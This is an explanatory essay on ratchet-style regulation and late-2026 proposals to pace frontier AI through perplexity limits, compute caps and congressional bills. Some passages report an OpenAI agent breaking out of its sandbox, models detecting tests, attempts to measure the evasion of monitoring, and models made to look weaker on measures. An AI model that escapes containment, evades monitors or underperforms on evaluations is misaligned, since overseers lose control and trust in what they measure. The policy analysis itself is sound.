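# Ratchet-style AI governance: step-by-step binding rules, published measures, and whether they take hold

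## What a regulatory ratchet is

A regulatory ratchet is a procedure for tightening rules in steps. A regulator starts with a modest requirement, makes firms report their results against a published measure, and raises the requirement as the results come in. The requirement is deliberately hard to lower again. The name comes from the ratchet wrench, whose toothed wheel turns in only one direction. Scholars have used the word, often critically, for federal rule-making, factory labour and state planning. Several 2026 proposals would govern advanced AI this way.

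### The parts, and some neighbours

Suppose a state limits leaks from chemical tanks to 100 litres a year per tank and fines any plant that leaks more. Most plants already meet the limit. Each plant must meter its leaks and publish the figure. Every two years the regulator compares the figures and may cut the limit, say to 80 litres and then to 50. The regulator would need a vote of the legislature to raise it again.

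That is a complete ratchet, with a first binding rule (the 100 litres), a published measure (the metered leak), a review that can raise the standard, and an obstacle to lowering it. The first rule can be lenient, as long as breaking it has legal consequences.

Without the review, the scheme becomes an ordinary statute, which is meant to settle the whole regime at once and can be changed only by a new act of the legislature. If the fine is missing instead, the scheme becomes a voluntary pledge, which a company can rewrite whenever keeping it becomes expensive, with some damage to its reputation.

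A gate is a threshold that a firm may cross only after it has shown that stated safeguards work. For example, a rule might bar a plant from opening a new tank until its alarm system has passed a test. Under a ratchet, the plant keeps running while the limit on it tightens. A ratchet fails when nobody tightens the limit, while a gate fails when someone lets a firm proceed on weak evidence. The two can be combined, with a gate at each step.

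A ratchet on paper may do nothing, so it helps to say what would count as success. A ratchet has taken hold when it passes four tests:

1. Firms obey the rule.
2. Somebody checks their reports.
3. The regulator tightens the rule because of what the reports show.
4. The rule survives attempts to loosen it.

The second test depends on what kind of report the firms produce. A reliable record is one that outsiders can check and that is hard to falsify. Cheap assurance is a report that an unsafe firm could issue about as easily as a safe one. The third test is about what caused the rule to tighten. If a legislature cuts the leak limit after an explosion, and nobody has read the meters, the rule is stricter but the ratchet has not worked. Nobody can judge the fourth until someone with power tries to weaken the rule.

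### Rules that pile up

In its older use, "regulatory ratchet" is a criticism. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan used it in *Going by the Book* (1982) to describe how rules accumulate in American government because agencies rarely remove them. The pattern is still a common complaint. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* puts the federal code at more than 175,000 pages, with thousands of new rules a year and few removals. The Mercatus Center, an institute that favours deregulation, blames a habit of responding to scandals and accidents by adding new requirements to old ones. Lee (2019), in *The Regulatory Ratchet*, similarly argued that regulation in American health care leads to more regulation. Nobody seriously disputes that the body of rules has grown, though page counts are a poor guide to how strict the rules are.

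A regulatory ratchet can occur even without bad rule-makers. The law-review article *Mozart and the Red Queen* describes a hypothetical benevolent monarch who writes only perfect rules for subjects eager to obey them. The rules still multiply because new problems keep arising and old ones change.

This kind of ratchet has a strong obstacle to lowering, but no published measure or scheduled review drives it. Even the obstacle is partly accidental, since a US agency that wants to repeal a rule must generally follow the same steps as one making a rule, including public comment and possible court review. Opponents of regulation have long championed such hurdles, as Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* recounts, and the argument over them shifted in 2017, when an administration committed to deregulation took office. These procedures slow tightening as well as repeal, so a working ratchet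 needs an obstacle that applies only to loosening.

### Rankings as the driving force

Sabel, O'Rourke and Fung (2000), in *Ratcheting Labor Standards*, turned the complaint into a design. They wanted to address abuse in the factories that supply global brands, and they thought the usual remedies, fixed rules and voluntary codes of conduct, were both inadequate. Fixed rules need inspectors that poor countries lack, and they can do harm. Enforcing a ban on child labour, for example, can push children out of factories and into prostitution. Voluntary codes let an indifferent company make a vague promise and hire a pliant monitor to vouch for it.

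Under their scheme, each firm discloses at least its wages, hours and working conditions to a certified monitor. The monitor ranks the firm against comparable firms on both its current conditions and how fast they are improving, then publishes the ranking and the method behind it. Monitors also compete with each other. Because their methods are public, outsiders can tell lenient inspections from demanding ones, so a firm with a good record has reason to choose a strict monitor. Once enough capable firms have adopted a practice, it becomes the minimum for all firms. Lagging firms can hardly claim that the new minimum is impossible, because competitors already meet it.

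Here the first binding duty is to disclose and be ranked, whereas the chemical-tank example starts with a performance limit. Sabel and colleagues describe enforceable standards as "the product—not the starting point" of the process.

The proposal was a discussion draft, and the evidence behind it was thin. The best-developed corporate example was Nike, which bought from more than 350 factories employing about 500,000 people. Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1992, added outside monitoring in 1994, gave labour and environmental scores double weight when rating its subcontractors, and cancelled some contracts over poor results. But the public could rarely see how companies like Nike produced their ratings, and Sabel and colleagues conceded that there was little research on whether such codes improved working conditions. The economist Pranab Bardhan, responding to the proposal, welcomed its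 flexible, locally adapted standards but thought its emphasis could harm the world's poorest people.

### The Paris cycle

The Paris Agreement of 2015 applied a ratchet to governments. Every five years, each party is legally required to file a nationally determined contribution, its plan for cutting emissions. Each new plan is expected to go beyond the last, and the parties review their collective progress between rounds. But each government decides what its plan contains, no outside body can make the plan more ambitious, and the treaty sets no penalty for missing a target.

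Most parties did not meet their duty to file on time in the round due in 2025. The original deadline was in February. By a later deadline of 30 September, only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced a target for 2035, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* gives 64. Both figures are under a third of the parties, and the number that filed by February cannot have been higher. However, the parties that had filed or announced a target accounted for about 63% of global emissions.

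By October 2026 about two thirds of countries had filed new pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) then published its Emissions Gap Report, which compares pledges each year with what the temperature goals require. Its summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), estimates that the new pledges, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path that still returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after overshooting it, requires a 45% cut. Another UN report, covered in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), estimated that the pledges would cut emissions by only 6% by 2035.

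The UNEP study projects 2.6°C of warming this century if governments fully deliver their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*. A separate analysis, Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), found that the round of pledges did not change projected warming under governments' 2030 and 2035 targets, which remained at 2.6°C.

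Paris does best on the second of the four tests, because outside analysts add up the pledges every year and publish the shortfall. It does badly on the first, because most governments filed late, and worse on the third, because a decade of published shortfalls has not produced pledges close to the necessary size. The United States' withdrawal counts against it on the fourth. In its 2025 report, summarised in University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), UNEP estimated that the withdrawal would cancel 0.1°C of progress. The next UN climate conference, in November 2026, ended without agreement on a proposed pact, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

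Emissions have grown more slowly since 2015, though, by an average of 0.8% a year compared with 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, based on figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much of this the pledge cycle caused, since cheap solar panels would have spread without it.

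### The ratchet effect

The law professor Ian Ayres, one of the first readers of the labour proposal, thought in *Monetize Labor Practices* that credible rankings might start a race to the top, but he worried about the emphasis on "ratcheting". Economists who studied central planning had already identified one good reason to worry. Planners tended to base next year's quota on this year's output, so factory managers took care not to do too well. This incentive to hide good performance when it would raise future targets is called the ratchet effect.

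Martin Weitzman gave it a simple form in "The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives" (1980). A manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above target. Each period the target moves up by a fraction *λ* of the amount by which the manager beat it. An extra unit today therefore earns *b* now, but raises the next target by *λ*, the one after by *λ*(1 − *λ*), and so on. With a discount rate of *r* per period, the manager's true reward for the extra unit comes to

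*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*).

If *r* is 10% and *λ* is one half, the manager keeps a sixth of the advertised bonus.

In "Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect" (1985), Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole argued that a planner destroys its own incentives in this way because it cannot commit in advance. The planner does not know at first how efficient the firm is. Once it learns from a good first result that the firm is efficient, it makes sense to ask for more. An efficient firm expects this and imitates an inefficient one, unless the planner pays it enough at the start to reveal itself.

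A regulator faces the same difficulty. Take a firm that receives a published safety score. Higher scores cost money but bring in customers. The yearly figures, in millions, are invented:

| Safety score | Cost | Extra revenue | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 80 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 90 | 30 | 21 | −9 |

The legal minimum in year one is 60. With no further tightening, the firm would choose 80 in both years and earn 8 in total. Suppose instead that the regulator sets the year-two minimum at the firm's year-one score plus ten points, and that the firm cannot leave the market. If the firm scores 80 in year one, it must reach 90 in year two, for a total of 4 − 9 = −5. If it scores 70, it must reach 80, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. A score of 60 followed by 80 gives only 4. So the firm scores 70, giving up 1 this year to avoid losing 13 next year. The regulator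 ends up with a year-two minimum of 80, which the firm would have met anyway, and a year-one safety score ten points lower than it would have been without the tightening.

Next, suppose the minimum is set at the best score in the industry plus ten, and a rival scores 80. The year-two minimum is now 90 whether our firm scores 80, 70 or 60. The firm's totals are −5, −6 and −9, so it chooses 80, because a lower score would reduce its total without lowering the minimum.

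This only partly solves the problem. If the rival scores only 70, our firm becomes the potential leader. A score of 80 would set next year's minimum at 90 and leave it with −5, while matching the rival's 70 leaves it with 7, so it holds back again. Basing the minimum on the best performer frees every firm except the best performer from the ratchet effect, and if there are only three or four serious competitors, they may all settle at 70 without communicating. A regulator can do better by basing each firm's target on the other firms' results, though that still does not stop collusion. However, a leader that could reach 90 more cheaply than its rivals might welcome a rule that hurts them more.

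The labour proposal has both tendencies. Its minimums follow what the better firms have achieved, which helps. But it also ranks firms on their rate of improvement, and a firm that starts low has more room to improve.

Nobody in this example lies. The firm scores 70 and reports 70. False reporting is a further problem, with its own field evidence.

### Whether to start small

One argument for a modest first rule is that regulators of a new or varied industry do not know what firms can achieve or which requirements will backfire, as with the child-labour bans, and a small mistake is easier to correct than a large one. Regulators can then use reports from the first round to decide what to require next. The political argument is that firms resist less when a rule requires only what some competitor already does. Sabel and colleagues expected compliance to be cheaper for the same reason. A firm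 that has spent money to comply also has some interest in seeing that slower competitors have to do the same.

This assumes that a second step follows. The chief objection is that a weak first rule can use up the public demand that would have produced a strong one. Nike's critics made this objection to its monitoring programme, which they said served to "avert more serious regulation". The disagreement is over whether a strong rule is more likely after a weak one or after a few more years with none. The American record suggests that rules tend to lead to more rules, but the Paris Agreement suggests that a cycle can repeat for a decade with very little tightening.

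A weak rule can also do harm directly, without lulling anybody. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled an AI product that passes through two firms. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. The simplest version of the model rests on these assumptions:

- Safety is a single number. The generalist brings it to *β₀*, and the specialist can then raise it to *β₁* but cannot lower it.
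- Revenue is proportional to final safety, *rβ₁*. The generalist takes a share *δ* and the specialist takes the rest. They bargain over *δ* before either invests.
- Costs rise with the square of each firm's contribution: *c₀β₀²* for the generalist and *c₁*(*β₁* − *β₀*)² for the specialist.
- The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms at the outset, and they always comply if they take part. If either stays out, both earn nothing.
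- Each firm maximises its own profit and correctly foresees what the other will do. There is one round of play.

When *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and there is no regulation, final safety is 0.50 however the firms split the revenue. With an even split, each firm contributes 0.25 and earns 0.1875.

Now consider a rule that imposes a minimum of 0.49 on the specialist alone, slightly below the level the firms reached without a rule. The generalist then knows that the specialist will bring the product up to 0.49. If the even split stayed in place, the generalist could contribute nothing and collect half of 0.49, or 0.245, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist would do all the work and keep almost no profit. In the full model, the firms anticipate this when they bargain. The generalist's share rises to about 88%, each firm contributes 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls to zero. Final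 safety is 0.49, lower than with no rule.

A loss of 0.01 is small, but the loss can be larger. By the same formulas, if the even split is fixed in advance, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 on the specialist alone lowers final safety to that minimum, so a badly placed rule could reduce safety by nearly a quarter of its unregulated level. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed split in which both firms get a share, some weak minimum of this kind backfires. They also found the effect in simulations of a richer version in which firms invest in performance as well.

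When the law sets minimums for both firms, 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and each firm earns 0.25, more than with no regulation. Both firms wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to follow through. Legal minimums bind them both, which may be part of why some companies ask for regulation.

These results depend on customers paying for safety and regulators catching every violation, both generous assumptions. The model also has only one round, so it leaves out the later tightening that a ratchet relies on. In the model, a minimum safety standard for the specialist cannot backfire once it reaches the level the firms would have chosen without regulation. The first rule to avoid is therefore one that applies only to downstream firms and requires slightly less safety than they already provide. If such a rule is adopted, any delay in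 its first review prolongs the damage.

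## Proposals to raise AI limits step by step

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of two rival American frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, each proposed limits on their own industry. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He was most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful versions of itself without human involvement.

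### OpenAI's rising limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman set out their plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports two principles: the limit on capability can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it crosses each threshold.

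The thresholds form a ratchet only if each one requires stricter safeguards than the last. In the chemical-tank example, the limit itself tightened. OpenAI's limit on capability is designed to loosen over time, so the required proof of safety has to become stricter instead. For example, a company might have to show that its monitoring catches 90% of planted misbehaviour before it crosses one threshold, and 99% before it crosses the next. If 90% were enough every time, the scheme would only set a schedule for building more powerful AI.

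A rising limit also changes who gains from delay. Plants keep their lenient rule if the regulator neglects to review the leak limit, but AI companies can't go beyond a capability limit until someone reviews it, so they have a strong reason to ask for a review and bring evidence. The drawback is that all the commercial pressure then falls on one judgement, whether the safeguards are good enough. In a reply to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to go on, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a limit applied honestly would not rise for a long time.

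Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. For the published measure, they proposed perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They did not give a timetable or say where to set the first limit, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to a company that did not.

The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had come slightly closer to naming a numerical limit eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for perplexity as a measure that all companies could share. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the logarithm of perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then today's auditing methods will work less well and models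 will detect tests more often. So he wants an industry standard with a first limit and a concrete milestone to meet before going past it. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not propose 0.70 as the limit, and colleagues soon stressed that this was not yet a specific proposal.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. He acknowledged that this is much shorter than the 60 days he had called for. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A 14-day wait is a natural first step for a ratchet, since a rule-maker could lengthen it to 30 days and then 60. But the pledge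 is voluntary, so Anthropic can shorten the wait just as easily.

Both companies argue that they cannot go much further alone. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

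### How loss and perplexity work

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Researchers then test it on text that was not in its training data and measure the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

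Take the invented text "the cat sat down", with each word as one token:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | cat | 1/8 | 2.08 |
| the cat | sat | 1/4 | 1.39 |
| the cat sat | down | 1/2 | 0.69 |

The average loss is 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, here exactly 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same three tokens probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, for an average loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. The average loss is also called "log-perplexity", and lower values of either measure mean a better predictor.

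Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that a good predictor is also a good compressor of text, and that most of what modern AI can do comes from training better compressors. He thinks surprising new abilities mainly appear when compression improves. If so, regulators could set a limit without guessing which dangerous ability to test for. The measure also works no matter how much of the research AI has done.

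OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same text from its own computer code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and fifteen months at the later one.

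The significance of the bend is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He thinks OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, so the fast rate should fade when the backlog runs out. The fast rate could continue if AI is speeding up the research itself. There are too few models from 2026 to tell which explanation is right.

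The bend could also be partly a measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that worry, and Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. OpenAI admits that the test text is small. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that was in 2024, too early to explain a bend in 2026.

Two broad indices of what models can do, ECI and MCI, show no such break in trend, which complicates the choice of a published measure. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesised that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens, which loss does not capture, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. Whatever the cause, OpenAI would have approached a limit based on loss unusually quickly in 2026, but one based on either index at roughly the usual pace.

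### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three weaknesses as the basis for a limit. It doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Companies can shift the figure by changing how they train or test. And a limit on loss would push them to put more work into reinforcement learning, which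 could be more dangerous.

Kaplan supports the argument with the figures below, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The capability score, AECI, is an index of overall ability.

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 0.876 | 137 |
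| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | | 140 |

These figures strongly support the complaint about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A law banning models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

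But the same table shows that loss is still informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the heavy reinforcement learning that went into o1 and o3, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scores 10 points higher. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled and reinforcement learning was advancing quickly, so they are close to the worst case for loss as a measure. OpenAI's losses have changed much more since then. The figures rule out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

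The table cannot show whether companies would game the measure, but they could do so by changing how their models split text into tokens. Suppose one model treats "downstairs" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4. Another splits the word into "down" and "stairs" and gives each part a probability of 1/2. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/4, yet the average loss per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would place them closer to any limit, as Davidmanheim notes. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters removes this distortion, since both models then have a loss of 0.139 per letter.

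Other tricks would be harder to correct. A company facing a limit on capability has an incentive to make its model look weaker than it is, as in the ratchet effect. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do this by sabotaging its model on a known text, but considers perplexity harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

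Even when nobody cheats, perplexity can favour a less accurate model because it also depends on confidence, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves. Suppose two models answer questions with two possible answers. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 80%, so its average loss is 0.50. The other is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99%. Its confident mistakes raise its average loss to 0.70. A regulator who looked only at loss would judge the more accurate model to be the weaker one.

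An inspector could look for doctored figures by comparing a model's loss with its capability. Performance far better than the loss suggests would be suspicious. But reinforcement learning produces the same pattern, as o3 shows, so a published number would not be reliable on its own. The inspector would also need access to the company's internal records to learn how it trained the model.

A limit on loss would give companies an incentive to turn to reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and a company that had reached its limit would look for similar gains. Kaplan's figures do not show whether this would be more dangerous. The usual worry is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, including those it got by gaming the test, whereas pretraining rewards only prediction. A second limit, on capability after all training,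 would remove much of the incentive, but the company would then have two figures to manage.

Kaplan counters with a proposal to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies and keep supporting outside evaluators who audit developers' efforts. Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that no solid science of alignment exists yet. Measuring evasion has a clear advantage over measuring loss because it directly addresses the question on which OpenAI wants to base the first threshold. But using several measures means somebody has to decide what to do when they conflict, and Kaplan, like Altman and Brockman, names no level at which a company must stop.

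### Measuring the work instead of the model

Anthropic had already suggested other measures in September, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An agent here is a model that carries out tasks on its own, often by handing parts to dozens of other agents.

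The measure of AI-led research separates work in which AI assists people from work in which it takes the lead, for instance by deciding which direction to pursue. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This measure is closer to the danger Amodei described than any loss figure, but it is currently a poor basis for a legal limit because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. A company near a limit of, say, 30% could reclassify a few decisions as human ones without anyone outside knowing.

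Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators check such figures from within the company, but this access does not by itself give the public a record it can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

Compute may be easier to verify because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute to any limit on finished models. He argues that if a law only stops companies from training models above some level, they will keep accumulating better methods, and capability will jump when the limit lifts or somebody steals those methods.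 A cap that covers experiments as well as large training runs would also slow the discovery of these methods.

Compute is an imperfect measure because a company can do more each year with the same amount. For this reason, Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity a better guide than compute alone. A fixed compute cap would allow capability to keep rising, and a regulator would have to lower the cap regularly just to hold the pace steady.

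There is also the question of which compute to count. A cap on everything would stop companies from serving customers and doing safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define the part that makes AI more capable. They want a definition that meets three conditions:

- Cutting the compute spent on these activities substantially slows AI progress.
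- This still holds if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the definition.
- Reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting all of a company's work would satisfy all three, but Westover and Sheffield accept some complexity so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders can keep access to the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, because wrongly exempting a capabilities project does more harm than wrongly counting a safety one. They ignore activities that use little compute. They would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if regulators found them too hard to police.

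The effect of reserving compute for safety depends heavily on those exemptions. Suppose a law required a company to reserve 25% of its compute for safety once its models reached a certain capability score. A company with 100 units would have to set aside 25. If it could relabel 15 units of existing work as safety, perhaps training that makes its products follow instructions more reliably, the law would shift only 10 units to safety from other uses. A reserved share also guarantees some safety work without capping the compute used for everything else. If the company doubled its compute to 200 units, it would owe 50 to safety and have 150 left, which is 50% more than its entire original supply. The company would also have a reason to keep its measured score just below the level at which the requirement begins.

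### Agreements between competitors

None of the measures so far are binding. Altman notes that AI companies agreed under a White House accord to establish standards and best practices, and he sees perplexity as a way to advance that aim. But a precise agreement to hold back raises a problem under American antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that jointly promise to delay better products can look like a cartel limiting output.

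Chatbot subscribers have already sued on this theory. The Associated Press (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. A working system of common limits would need a signed agreement with numerical limits, which would be stronger evidence than public support for a policy.

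Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The fear about any exemption is that companies could use safety talks to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

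One way around this problem is for each company to make its own commitment to the common limits, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. Separate commitments are legally safer than a joint promise, though perhaps not entirely safe if the companies coordinate the details beforehand. They are also weaker, because any company can withdraw alone. A statute would deal with both problems, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress are not conspiring with one another and cannot cancel the limit when a competitor pulls ahead.

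### Who would make the steps binding

Anthropic has drafted such a statute, but little in it could become stricter over time. Politico obtained the confidential draft in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

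Outside evaluators would periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or any standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The condition on payment does not prevent this, because a company can hire a more relaxed evaluator next time. Sabel and colleagues' remedy for lenient factory monitors was to make the monitors' methods public.

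The power to block would also be slow to use. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court with a detailed case of its own, beyond anything the evaluators had found. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model.

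The draft's worst feature for a ratchet is that the department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's, so only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter. Audits could reveal the same problem every year without anything changing. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft. Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the language on overriding state laws "not precise enough".

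Members of Congress have made three stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim said in October would override much the same state laws as Anthropic's draft.

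| Proposal | Who examines the models | What could stop or slow a model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators | The government could block a dangerous model | Introduced in July, since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a federal regulator | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed; not law |
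| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The government could block a dangerous model or limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | A federal court could block a model that posed an imminent risk | Privately circulated draft, under revision |

The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the duty to undergo evaluation would have to be the first rule. That resembles the labour proposal, which also began with disclosure. The MONITOR Act comes closest to OpenAI's idea of a gate, but its approval comes before release, while Pachocki wants a limit on development. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so a gate at release misses much of the risk that worries Amodei.

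The SAFE AI Act has the clearest means of controlling the pace, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. To use that power, officials would have to choose a measure of growth, so the disagreement between Pachocki and Kaplan would have legal consequences. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which would give companies a financial reason for caution even before anyone set a limit. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at METR's recent rate, it would drop by another 0.23 in that time, more than the difference between GPT-4o and the bottom of Pachocki's window.

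The British government is further from legislating. A parliamentary committee has called for a dedicated AI bill, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

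## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The AI proposals are too new to have a track record, but American reactors have faced rising standards for more than forty years. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation got out.

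Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design. A valve stuck open there too, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in about twenty minutes, so it was only a near miss. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

### An industry that inspects itself

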